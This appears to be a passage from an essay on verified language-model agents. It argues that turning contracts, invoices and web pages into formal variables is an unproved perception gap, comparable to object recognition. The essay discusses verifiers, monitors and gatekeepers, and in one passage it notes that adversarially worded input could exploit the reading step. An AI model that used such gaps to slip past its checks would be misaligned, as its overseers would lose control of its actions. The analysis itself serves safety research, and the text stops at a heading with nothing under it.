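# Natural-language inputs as a perception gap for verified language-model agents

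## What a verified agent proves, and what it takes from text

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as looking up a booking, editing a file or sending a payment. Developers mostly try to keep such agents safe by testing them, or by having a second model judge each action before it runs. A verified agent has a stronger safeguard, a mathematical proof that its actions satisfy a stated rule. The proof holds relative to a formal description of the world, with named variables such as an amount or a date. When the agent works from instructions, contracts and web pages, something must first turn that text into values for the variables, and the proof does not cover this step. Critics regard the step as a form of the old machine perception problem of identifying objects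 from pixels. Proponents answer that software can parse language into typed representations, which are records whose fields accept only declared kinds of value, and that people and other programs can then check these records.

### World model, specification, verifier

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the architecture that such proofs need. A world model describes the agent's environment mathematically, with variables and rules for how actions change them. A safety specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable in terms of those variables. A verifier is a program that checks a proof, or computes a bound, showing that the agent satisfies the specification in the world model. The agent's outputs go to the verifier, and only those that pass take effect.

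The paper's appendix defines these terms formally. A policy, which represents the agent, takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over pairs of next observation and next state. It returns a set because the designers may not know the exact probabilities. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range.

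The policy receives observations, not the states themselves. The definition therefore includes perception, as the part of the world model that links each state to the observations it produces. For a thermometer, an engineer can specify that link with a known margin of error. For a web page, it would take a probability distribution over everything a supplier might publish, given that the work ended on a certain day, and it is hard to see how anyone would write that down with confidence. The usual shortcut is to let a separate component convert the input into variable values and to run the proof as if those values were the true state.

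Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications by how much safety each kind would give if successfully built, from Level 0 (no specification) to Level 7 (a complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts). At Level 2, a black-box AI system interprets a rule written in natural language. For example, a language model might judge each payment against the rule "Never pay for late work". Level 3 specifications are formal rules written by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. Level 4 specifications use logic at the top level but rely on uninterpreted neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states. At Level 5, AI assembles the specification entirely from parts that people have audited.

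### The gap, with a camera and with a contract

If a car's world model contains the variable *pedestrian ahead*, an engineer can prove that the car brakes whenever the variable is true. But proving that the variable is true whenever a person stands in the road would require a formal account of what people look like in pixels. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the contrast with a physicist, who can typically program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. The perception gap is the part of a safety argument that rests on an unproved mapping from raw input to world-model variables.

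Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, calculated how the perception gap affects a controller's guarantee. Their simulated car must stop beside a stretch of sidewalk if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. Its controller for pedestrians is correct by construction, but it accepts whatever label the perception module supplies. In their illustrative error rates, the module labels a harmless object "pedestrian" two times in fifteen. For the slowest car, which can halt in a single step, the rule against needless stops holds with probability 13/15, or about 87%, even though the controller has no fault. With a real pedestrian present, faster cars generally do worse than slow ones, since they have fewer chances to recover from a wrong label before they reach the spot.

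Designers can avoid defining a correct image classifier by specifying safety for the whole system instead. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this is sometimes easy even when formalizing safety for a component is hopeless. For a car, "keep five metres from obstacles" is a good formal rule. Such a rule makes the specification easier to write, but it doesn't close the gap, because the car still relies on the perception module to detect obstacles.

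A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how such a variable can go wrong outside a simulation. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) recounts that several sensors on an Uber test vehicle had detected the pedestrian, but the system never settled on one class for her. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and that whenever it changed an object's class, it ignored the object's tracking history when predicting a new path. The agency also wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. A proof about braking would not have addressed either the unstable label or the failure to account for jaywalking.

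With text, the unproved part is the text-to-variable mapping: the step, usually the work of a language model, that turns a text into values of world-model variables or into a formal goal or rule. Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent, "Pay the Hartley invoice if the work was finished on time." The agent opens the contract, a PDF, and the supplier's web page, which shows the invoice and a completion notice. It must fill in the payee, the amount, the completion date and the deadline, and it also needs the contract price, because the company has had the following rule proved of its agent:

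*The agent pays only if completion date ≤ deadline and amount ≤ contract price.*

Both documents are accurate. The completion notice reads "04/05", which to a British roofer means 4 May.

| Variable | Source | Correct value | Value the agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Contract | Hartley Roofing | Hartley Roofing |
| Contract price | Contract | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Deadline | Contract | 30 April | 30 April |
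| Amount | Web page | £11,400 | £11,400 |
| Completion date | Web page | 4 May | 5 April |

The verifier compares 5 April with 30 April and £11,400 with £12,000, and approves the payment. Every step of the proof is valid, but the company has paid for work that came in four days late. Typed fields do not catch the error because 5 April is a valid date. The payee is even less protected, since the rule does not mention it. The agent could send the money to Hartley Plumbing and still satisfy the specification.

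This rule looks like Level 3, a hand-written formula for a limited property, if the specification leaves out the language model that supplies the dates. If the model is included, the arrangement is closer to Level 4, logic that relies on learned bindings between words and facts. A vendor has an obvious reason to leave the model out.

### A verified agent in practice

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of this kind. A language model writes each plan in a small programming language. Dafny, an automated verifier, then checks that every tool call meets its stated conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. If full verification fails within the allowed retries, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan. In either case, a monitor checks each call again just before it runs and blocks it if it would break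 a rule. Across 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and computer work such as file handling, with four different language models, no run violated a specification. The rival methods kept at most 93% of tasks free of violations. An agent can still obey every rule without doing what the customer wanted, and task success ranged from 9.3% to 90.4% depending on the model and the set of tasks.

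One of the airline rules requires the amount of a refund to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which stops the model from inventing a figure. The formula tracks only where the number came from, so whether it is right depends on the lookup. He and colleagues say that plan verification assumes that the tool contracts, the formal descriptions of what each tool requires and returns, match how the tools really behave. The monitor compares each result with its contract and aborts on a mismatch, but a wrong date in the right form would pass unless the contract ruled it out. The assumption is mild for an airline's reservation database. If a PDF and a supplier's web page replace the database, verification also has to assume that a language model reads both correctly.

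### Text that sets goals and text that reports facts

Instructions and policies determine the purchasing agent's goal or specification, while documents and web pages determine its believed state, meaning what it takes to be the case. The two differ in what needs correcting when the words and the world disagree. If the agent has recorded that the roofers finished on 5 April, but they finished on 4 May, the record needs correcting. If the company has paid for late work despite a policy of paying only for punctual work, the error is in the payment, not the policy.

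An error in a rule does different damage from an error in the facts it is applied to. Suppose a language model, translating the company's policy into logic, mistakes a clause about thirty-day payment terms for a grace period and writes *completion date ≤ deadline + 30 days*. The verifier will then approve every job that is up to 30 days late. Reading contracts more accurately will not help, and strict enforcement will only make the wrong payments more consistent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about formal planning models, saying that verifying one whose preconditions and effects are semantically wrong provides "false assurance". A misread completion date, by contrast, affects one payment, or the few that rely on the same notice. The rule is still right, and an auditor can find the mistake by comparing the record with the notice, but every new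 document carries the same risk of being misread.

A policy can also get more human attention than an input such as an invoice, because it is short and seldom changes. He and colleagues had a model draft the rules for each set of tasks, then checked them by hand against each clause of the policy. This took a few hours per set and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas, which the agent reuses from task to task. When they audited their results, they still found rules that the process had encoded wrongly or missed. *interwhen* (2026) describes a more automated version, in which a model writes a specification, a checking program, and a proof in Lean (a language in which a computer checks every step) that the program matches the specification. People must still confirm that the specification matches the written policy and that its rules do not conflict. It is reasonable for an expert to spend an afternoon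 reviewing a rule that will govern thousands of payments, but nobody will spend that long on a single invoice.

Instructions are awkward because they set goals, as policies do, but are new with each task, as documents are. He et al. use the request "Cancel reservation RES123" as an example. Their rule requires the agent to check, before cancelling a reservation, that the customer has not already flown on that same reservation. A plan that used RES132 for both the check and the cancellation would satisfy this rule, as long as nobody had flown on RES132. The proof shows that the plan follows the policy, but not that it matches what the customer typed.

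A single document can also supply both facts and part of the rule. The Hartley contract includes a deadline, which is a fact about the deal, but it may also define completion as the day an inspector signs off, and that definition belongs in the rule. If the agent's world model has no variable for an inspection, filling in the other five variables carefully won't make up for the omission.

### How much the reading step contributes

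The risk divides neatly. Call a payment bad if it breaks the rule on the true facts or goes to the wrong company. Let p be the verifier's bound on the chance of a bad payment when all five variables are correct, and let q be the chance that the agent has misread at least one. A bad payment either happens with every variable correct, which has probability at most p, or happens alongside a misreading, which has probability at most q. Hence

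P(bad payment) ≤ p + q.

Suppose the verifier has proved that the chance of failure is at most one in a million when the agent reads its input correctly, and that the agent misreads each field 0.5% of the time (an assumed rate). The chance of misreading at least one of five fields cannot exceed 5 × 0.005, or 2.5%, whether or not the errors are independent. The total chance of failure is then at most 2.5001%. Misreading contributes 25,000 times as much to that total as the proved bound does, so making the proved bound a thousand times tighter would barely change it.

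Over a hundred invoices the agent reads 500 fields. If the errors are independent, the chance that it reads all of them correctly is 0.995 to the power 500, or about 8%. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for world models in general. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If all hundred suppliers use one template, so that any misreading repeats on every invoice, the chance of at least one error drops from about 92% back to at most 2.5%, but any error affects all hundred invoices.

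To bring the reading term down to the level of the proof, each field would need an error rate of two in ten million. Showing this by random sampling, with 95% confidence, would require the system to read about fifteen million fields in a row without a mistake, all of them typical of the documents the agent will meet in use. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for proofs largely because tests give weak assurance, since they assume that test inputs resemble real ones. An agent that reads its facts from text still depends on that assumption.

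The 2.5% is an upper bound, however, and the true figure may be well below it, because not every misreading causes a violation. If the roofers finished on 14 April and the agent records 12 April, the payment still goes out correctly. If it records 14 May, the agent withholds money that the company owes, which is bad for Hartley but breaks no rule about when to pay. Only errors that move a value across a threshold in the dangerous direction, or that change the payee or the sum paid, produce a bad payment.

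The agent could also be more cautious. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann (2025) concedes that the guarantees concern a model of the world and that no model is perfect, but she answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. It may specify only that a temperature is below 50, for example. The purchasing agent could likewise record the completion date "04/05" as either 5 April or 4 May. The verifier would then have to refuse the payment, because one of the two dates breaks the rule, and the agent could ask someone. For that field, the reading term becomes the chance that the true date is not among those recorded. That chance should be smaller, though the proof does not supply it either.

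## The argument that reading text is a perception problem

Critics of guaranteed safe AI rarely mention contracts or web pages. They write about viruses, drones and Mars landers, and their complaint is that nobody can model the physical world precisely enough. But the objection carries over to an agent that reads its facts, and in that form it has four steps:

1. A guarantee covers only the variables in the world model.
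2. When an agent works from text, a learned mapping supplies the values of those variables.
3. No formal statement defines when that mapping is correct, because correctness depends on what the text means.
4. So the guarantee is conditional on something as unproved as object recognition.

The argument as a whole is a reconstruction. Critics have published the claim about the model's variables, and proponents accept it. The dependence on a learned mapping and the difficulty of defining a correct translation appear mainly in papers on language-model agents, which are not critiques of guaranteed safe AI. The comparison with object recognition has the least published support. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) comes close by placing the written description of a situation under the heading "Perception / Prompt Input", but it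 doesn't argue that reading resembles seeing.

### Guarantees about a model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is the bluntest published version of the objection. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, distinguishes the properties people want, the specification of what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. He argues that formal methods of every kind struggle with the gaps between them. He says of the problem that, with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. He still wants formal verification in the portfolio of safety research, but he objects to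 papers that over-claim.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which Ammann quotes throughout her reply to critics, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. For example, the Perseverance lander's engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee about the landing. Dickson mainly disputes Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's claim, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), that people can precisely model physical, digital and even social systems as formal systems.

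The dispute over physics hardly matters for an agent that reads. Dalrymple and colleagues believe that the best current physical theories are completely accurate in certain domains. But they add in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physics alone. Similarly, the purchasing agent can't deduce from physical laws whether a roofer who writes "04/05" means April or May.

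The proponents' main reply is that the objection applies to every approach to AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Ammann repeats the point and doubts that her approach needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than most of its rivals.

The comparison is right, since a company that only tests its purchasing agent also assumes that the agent will read dates correctly next month. The claim about explicitness is weaker, because a world model with a variable called *completion date* contains no assumption about reading. The assumption becomes explicit only if the designers model the link between the true date and the notice, or attach a condition to the certificate, such as a maximum error rate for dates. If they take the usual shortcut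 of treating the recorded values as true in the proof, the assumption is as hidden as in an unverified system. It may be even more hidden, since people who hear that an agent is "proved safe" have less reason to look for it.

### Where the values come from

Dickson comes closest to the problem of reading when he discusses initial conditions. He argues that to prove something about the world, a system needs both rules and sufficiently detailed and complete data about the world's initial state. He thinks such data, for example about human bodies and brains, will be unavailable for most serious AI threats. The purchasing agent needs only five values, but it faces a version of the same difficulty because it has to get them from somewhere.

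Ammann answers that a cautious model can work with bounds and doesn't need complete data. In a comment under her post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and informative. The purchasing agent illustrates his concern. If the model allows that a clerk at the roofing firm might type any date, no completion notice proves anything, and the verifier has to refuse every invoice. If the model allows only that the clerk might swap the day and month, the verifier can approve some payments, but the guarantee assumes that clerks make no other mistakes.

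Djaffal and colleagues measured how far a learned mapping can stray while passing every mechanical check. They gave five language models written descriptions of situations and asked for complete world models, with players, states, actions and probabilities, which is a bigger job than filling in five fields. In the most controlled part of the study, the situations were nine simple games with known rules, and the researchers had written a reference model for each. Of 135 generated models, 134 were mechanically valid, meaning that they ran, their probabilities added up, and their states and actions fitted together. All 135 passed an automated checklist of expected content. Only 28 of the 134 valid models had exactly the same structure as the reference, and the most common fault was extra structure.

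The 106 outputs that did not match the reference are not all wrong. The comparison ignores naming and order, but the score still changes if a model splits one state into two or describes the game in finer detail. Claude Opus 5 matched the reference once in 27 attempts and the much older Llama 3.3 70B nine times, so the score probably doesn't measure understanding alone. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Still, a verifier would have accepted all 134 outputs as well-formed input. Planners and verifiers work on the structure they receive, so even differences that look harmless can change what they prove.

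However, in a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro (also a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*) describes a verified system that doesn't depend on a learned mapping. A complicated AI system may run any computation, but it must submit a proof with each solution, and a simple program that takes little compute, called a "gatekeeper", checks the proof. Omohundro wants powerful AI that accepts only formally stated problems, so someone would have to turn a PDF into a formal problem before giving it to the system. If a language model did that, the learned mapping would still exist, but outside the system's boundary.

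Omohundro's exchange with Hatfield-Dodds over DNA shows how people can take the mapping's place. Hatfield-Dodds had mocked the idea that a DNA synthesis machine should formally verify that its output is safe for humans, which he thought would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had not proposed this. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe and list them, and the gatekeeper would only check that a requested sequence is on the list. This works because experts make the hard judgement in advance. The more ambitious version does appear in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, where one example relies on a world model of how molecular structures relate to disease.

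To avoid paying the wrong supplier, the company could have an employee confirm once that a certain bank account belongs to Hartley Roofing. From then on, a simple program compares account numbers, so Hartley Plumbing never gets the money. But nobody can approve the completion date in advance, because each job has a new one. A language model has to read it unless an employee types it in or the supplier sends it in a fixed format.

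### When a reading is correct

The claim that no formal statement defines a correct reading is false if taken literally. "The recorded completion date equals the actual completion date" is a formal statement, and any model that contains both dates can express it. But a verifier cannot establish it from the characters "04/05", because nobody has a formal account of everything suppliers might write. A fairer version of the claim is that no formal condition on the text itself picks out the correct reading. This seems true of ordinary prose, but it is false for an online form with a field marked year-month-day, because the form's rules determine how to read the entry.

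*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contains the nearest thing to this argument in print. It discusses translating an organisation's written rules about what an agent may do into formal rules that a simple program can enforce. Existing approaches typically leave the translation to a language model, and nobody validates the result. The paper proposes a test called mutual entailment, which requires the written source and the formal policy to agree on every authorisation decision in every state that the deployment can reach. This test is well defined only once somebody has fixed a set of named predicates and what each of them refers to, so it does not refute the critics' argument against such a formal criterion. For example, a contract might say that payment falls due when the work is "completed", which could mean the day the roofers leave or the day the inspector signs off. Each meaning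 calls for a different formal policy, and mutual entailment cannot determine which policy is right.

Djaffal and colleagues also plan to rely on people to judge world models for situations with no reference model. In one of their scenarios, a robot is setting out seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host company has asked for mixed-gender tables, but a member of staff privately tells the robot that the venue prefers to seat men and women separately. Two language models turned this description into visibly different world models, and it isn't obvious that either is right. Human annotators will read each scenario and mark what a world model must include, what it plausibly may include and what it must leave out. Their annotations will be the standard for judging both the world models and a language model that looks for errors in them. The annotators have not started work, so for now the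 study has only automated checks of meaning. Those checks may be too coarse, because adding the name of the country to a scenario changed the structure that most of the models produced but barely changed their scores.

Proponents have said something similar about specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Formalizing the rule would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many kinds of facts. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, so people will disagree about borderline cases. Ammann goes further and says she does not consider the approach promising for chatbots: "natural language is such an open domain that formally specifying safety seems intractable".

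Ammann's concession is about what a chatbot produces. A chatbot can produce any sentence, and the harm depends on who hears it. The purchasing agent produces only payments, and a one-line formula defines which payments are acceptable, but its inputs are as open as any chatbot's. Her concession therefore doesn't settle whether the critics are right about reading for an agent with open inputs and restricted outputs. It does suggest that a leading proponent doesn't expect to formalize meaning in general, which a full definition of correct reading would require.

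Proponents could instead specify safety for the whole system, as the car's five-metre rule does, and this works for some payment rules. If the company itself sets a cap of £12,000 on any single payment, the cap holds however badly the agent reads. But applying the rule against paying for late work still requires reading a date from the documents.

### Whether narrow domains are enough

Proponents can also accept the whole argument and say that it concerns applications they never promised. Ammann thinks guaranteed safe AI works best where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as in electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. She considers it less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out in large numbers. Each application might be narrow, but the method for producing them could be general, and securing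 software and critical infrastructure would already be very valuable.

In his comment, Hatfield-Dodds is exasperated that advocates describe the approach as suited to "well-understood closed domains, excluding e.g. natural language" when they discuss its feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue for its importance. He admits that the two claims often come from different people.

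The claims are compatible, because people may well need a guarantee that nobody can yet give them. But Hatfield-Dodds has found a real gap, because much of the AI that people now worry about consists of language models that act on what they read, and a guarantee that excludes natural language doesn't cover their reading. Another commenter on Ammann's post asks whether the proposal means not building certain systems or using them only for tasks that people can formally verify, and in the second case, what fraction of economically valuable work would be left. That last question seems to be the right one, and Ammann's post doesn't estimate the fraction.

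Her own list shows how hard the boundary is to draw. It includes supply chains, and engineers do model the flow of goods through a network of warehouses well. But supply chains also depend on purchase orders, contracts and emails. The Hartley payment is a small part of a supply chain, and whether it goes wrong depends on how one person at a roofing firm writes a date.

The research has moved towards domains with formal inputs. ARIA, a British research agency, funds a programme on these ideas that Dalrymple founded and Ammann now directs. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, that the original plan in early 2024 was to show frontier AI working in business- and safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now concentrates on a toolkit for mathematical assurance and on cybersecurity. ARIA attributes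 the change to the rapid advance of frontier models, so the move is not evidence that open domains proved too difficult. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published, the programme's leaders say they dropped plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because they expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark proposes using powerful neural networks to write formally verified code instead of deploying the networks directly. His team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal, and he reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Source code suits the method because it is already a formal object, so a verifier can work on the program itself without a language model having to infer the program's state. Someone still has to specify formally what the app should do.

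These results fit Dickson's prediction more than they rebut it. He expected AI to help with proving theorems, but argued that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. Making proofs easier to produce does not make invoices easier to read correctly. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling as well, with people still auditing the models.

The appeal to narrow domains is a good defence of the research programme, but anyone who uses it to defend a verified agent that reads ordinary documents concedes the argument. The remaining option is to restrict the documents themselves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves open whether restrictions such as a fixed schema could make the check on a translation reliable enough for a meaningful guarantee.

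### What follows if every step holds

Even if the critics are right at each step, and the purchasing agent's guarantee depends on a mapping that nobody has proved correct, it follows only that the mapping is like object recognition in lacking a proof. This implies nothing about how often either one fails. An unproved component may make a mistake once in eight cases or once in a million, and people can find out which by measuring.

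The guarantee may still be valuable, depending on how often the agent would break the rule after reading everything correctly. On the tasks that He and colleagues used to test SOTERIA, every rival method left violations in at least 7% of cases. Suppose an unverified purchasing agent breaks the payment rule in 7% of cases when it reads the facts correctly, and misreads at least one field in at most 2.5% of cases, as assumed earlier. Its total risk of a bad payment is then at most 9.5%. A proof that reduces the 7% to one in a million lowers this upper bound to 2.5001%. But if the unverified agent breaks the rule only once in a thousand payments, the bound falls only from 2.6% to 2.5001%, and the company might do better to spend its money on more accurate reading.

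Hatfield-Dodds's remark that the problem has only moved is therefore less damaging than it sounds, because the remaining problem is easier to handle. Without a proof, the company has to ask whether the agent will behave acceptably whatever it encounters, which no employee can answer. Once there is a proof and somebody has checked the rule, an employee only has to confirm that five recorded values are right for each payment, which takes a minute or two with the contract and the notice. In the comments on Ammann's post, a researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI similarly argues that guarantees for the parts of a system and the connections between them confine errors to places where the world model or the specification doesn't fit the world. The same researcher mostly agrees with Hatfield-Dodds's talk but sees no reason to stop working on the approach.

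This defence is weakest when somebody wants the agent to fail. The 2.5% figure applies to suppliers who write invoices in the ordinary way, but a dishonest supplier can choose wording that the agent is likely to misread. Omohundro argues for proofs on the ground that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every vulnerability. If he is right, they are likely to exploit the reading step too. He adds that proofs about the software are enough for security when adversaries can attack only through the digital channels that designers intended. But an invoice arrives through such a channel, and the company can still pay for work that was late even if the software handles the invoice exactly as its designers proved it would.

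## Whether words are easier than pixels to tie to the world

Mapping pixels to the world and mapping words to the world may differ in difficulty, even though both mappings lack a proof. A car has to find the pedestrian among millions of unlabeled brightness values, whereas the purchasing agent receives a notice with the word "completed" next to a date. How much that difference matters depends on grounding, which is whatever ties a symbol or variable to what it stands for in the world.

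### What text offers

Text comes in discrete units, so any two computers will agree on whether the seven characters "£11,400" match another string. A camera never produces exactly the same image of a roof twice, so a program can't recognise the roof by looking for an identical picture. Grammar also gives text structure. In "Hartley invoiced the company", the word order shows who billed whom.

Text also comes with its categories already named. Uber's engineers had to choose the classes their test vehicle would use, and the software then had to sort shapes into them. A clerk at the roofing firm has already chosen the word "completed" for the completion notice, so much of the recognition is done before the agent reads it.

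SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT in 1968, shows how well words can be tied to the things they describe. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) recount in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, it obeyed English commands about blocks, cones and balls in a simulated world. Hand-written rules tied words such as "red" and "block" to features of the virtual objects. An axiom that no two blocks can be in the same place ruled out any interpretation that would have put them there. SHRDLU's "block" clearly refers to blocks because the programmer who made them also decided what the word stood for. A company can partly control what words refer to by using a form that makes suppliers pick the type of job from a fixed list.

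An employee can audit a recorded value by checking the words it came from. People can audit photographs too, and are very good at spotting pedestrians, but a car can't wait for someone to look, whereas an invoice can wait a day. Text, unlike a patch of grey pixels, also usually has an author who can explain what it meant. For example, the company can ring Hartley Roofing and ask which month "04/05" meant.

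### What text leaves open

The obvious objection is that a system can read words correctly even when what they describe does not exist. *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), by the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, describes two false alarms in the American missile-warning system. In October 1960, the station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large contingent of Soviet missiles because the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not predicted. On another occasion, an operator mistakenly mounted a training tape, containing a simulated full-scale attack, on a computer that then happened to take over from the primary machine. The simulation was briefly mistaken for a real attack. The Thule system misinterpreted an echo from a real object, but the tape held orderly records of missiles that did not exist, so perceiving the records better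 would not have helped.

The same string can also refer to different things in different contexts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give examples in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto but may be about a car in London. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130 cm five-year-old compared with other five-year-olds, but false compared with people in general. They argue that the speaker's intention determines which meaning applies, within the limits of local conventions.

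Predicates such as "on time" and "harm" are vague. If a roof is due by 30 April, and the last tile goes on at 11 p.m. that day but the scaffolding comes down the next morning, it is unclear whether the roof was finished on time. Whoever wrote a report may also be mistaken or lying, and careful reading alone can't rule that out.

### Symbols that a program handles by shape

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) is the best-known statement of the worry about how words connect to things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of a formal system's symbols could belong to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He imagined trying to learn Chinese, with no other language to start from, using a Chinese–Chinese dictionary in which every entry leads only to further entries. He proposed connecting some symbols to the senses through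 stored traces of how objects look and detectors for the features that distinguish categories.

A verifier is the kind of system Harnad had in mind. It compares 5 April with 30 April by form alone, and if a programmer renamed *completion date* to *x7* throughout, every proof would still be valid. Putting the text into a typed representation doesn't change this. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols, and that formal representations such as first-order logic have the same problem.

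But Harnad wants meaning that a system has without help from an interpreter, while the company only needs the recorded date to match the day the roofers finished. Meaning that depends on an interpreter is good enough for that, as it is for a train timetable.

Harnad has since made a point that supports this more relaxed view in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a response to work by Luciano Floridi and colleagues. He maintains that language models have no grounding at all and "cheat" by exploiting text that grounded people wrote. Yet he accepts that such a model can explain new words to a person who already understands the words in the explanation. By his account, a person may need to learn as few as a thousand words directly, by acting on things and being corrected, and can then learn the rest from definitions, even those an ungrounded model writes.

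An employee who reviews the agent's records can therefore supply the grounding that the agent lacks. If the agent pays without review, no one supplies that grounding before the money is sent.

### Traces and reports

Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, made the distinction that best separates a camera image from a sentence. In *Meaning* (1957), he compared spots that mean measles with three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full. The spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, whereas the rings mean the bus is full even if the conductor rings by mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. Natural meaning typically rests on a causal relation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains. Non-natural meaning requires someone to intend to produce an effect in an audience, partly by getting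 the audience to recognise that intention.

One of Grice's examples closely fits the comparison with vision. Someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would do so only if he took it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle.

The car's camera produces photographs, while a completion notice is closer to the drawing, because its author's belief is an additional link between the event and the variable, where errors can enter. Light from the scene causes the pixels regardless of what anyone intends, so if the car takes a poster of a person for a person, the mistake lies in what the software inferred from the image. The purchasing agent can understand the notice exactly as the clerk meant it and still record a false date, because the clerk had the date wrong.

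That link also makes text convenient. Someone at Hartley Roofing looked at the roof and judged that it counted as complete, which a vision system would have to work out from photographs. The agent skips the hardest part of perception by relying on a person who has already done it. This is a useful shortcut, but a safety argument that mentions only the language model's accuracy leaves out the person's observation and judgment.

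Grice also described how people work out what an author meant. They assume normal usage unless they have a good reason not to. When in doubt, they look at the context. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Sometimes they ask what the author meant. Language models can imitate the first two habits, and designers can build an agent that asks.

Some writing doesn't fit neatly on Grice's non-natural side. *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* argues that instruments that display information in words or other conventional symbols blur his distinction. For example, the time stamp that a mail server puts on a message consists of digits, but a clock caused them, without anyone deciding to communicate the time. An engineer can state the clock's margin of error, as with a thermometer. Such a record is discrete like text and causally linked to the world like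 a sensor reading, so it is close to the best input a verified agent could get.

### Concepts that nobody can finish defining

Grice's distinction doesn't help with "on time" or "harm", because the problem is in the concepts themselves. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts have *Porosität*, or porosity, which William Kneale suggested calling "open texture" in English. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains that however tightly people define an expression, there are still possible situations, perhaps remote ones, in which there is no right answer to whether it applies. Waismann's examples included a gigantic cat, a friend who disappears and radioactive gold. In a passage that Zeifert quotes in *Rethinking Hart*, he wrote that "we cannot foresee completely all the possible circumstances" in which a statement is true or false.

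According to *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle*, more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. The company can make "on time" less vague by adding "by midnight on 30 April, with the scaffolding removed". But if the roofers finish on the 28th and a storm strips the roof on the 29th, the new wording doesn't settle whether the job was done on time. A more careful lawyer might have added a clause about storms, but no lawyer will anticipate every such case.

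This is a real difficulty for verified agents, but reading doesn't cause it. The concept *pedestrian* also has open texture. A child driving a toy car along the kerb is a hard case however sharp the camera is. Designers of both vision and reading systems have to decide what their variables cover. If anything, the payment case is easier, because the payment can wait while somebody decides.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about what people can know. The distinction matters in practice for an agent. If the company doesn't know whether the roof was whole on 30 April, a dated photograph might settle the matter. But if the meaning of "completed" doesn't settle whether it applies to a roof that lasted one day, more evidence won't help, and someone with the authority to decide must do so. An agent that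 records both situations as "information missing" will keep looking for a document even when no document could answer the question.

### The informal sentence behind each variable

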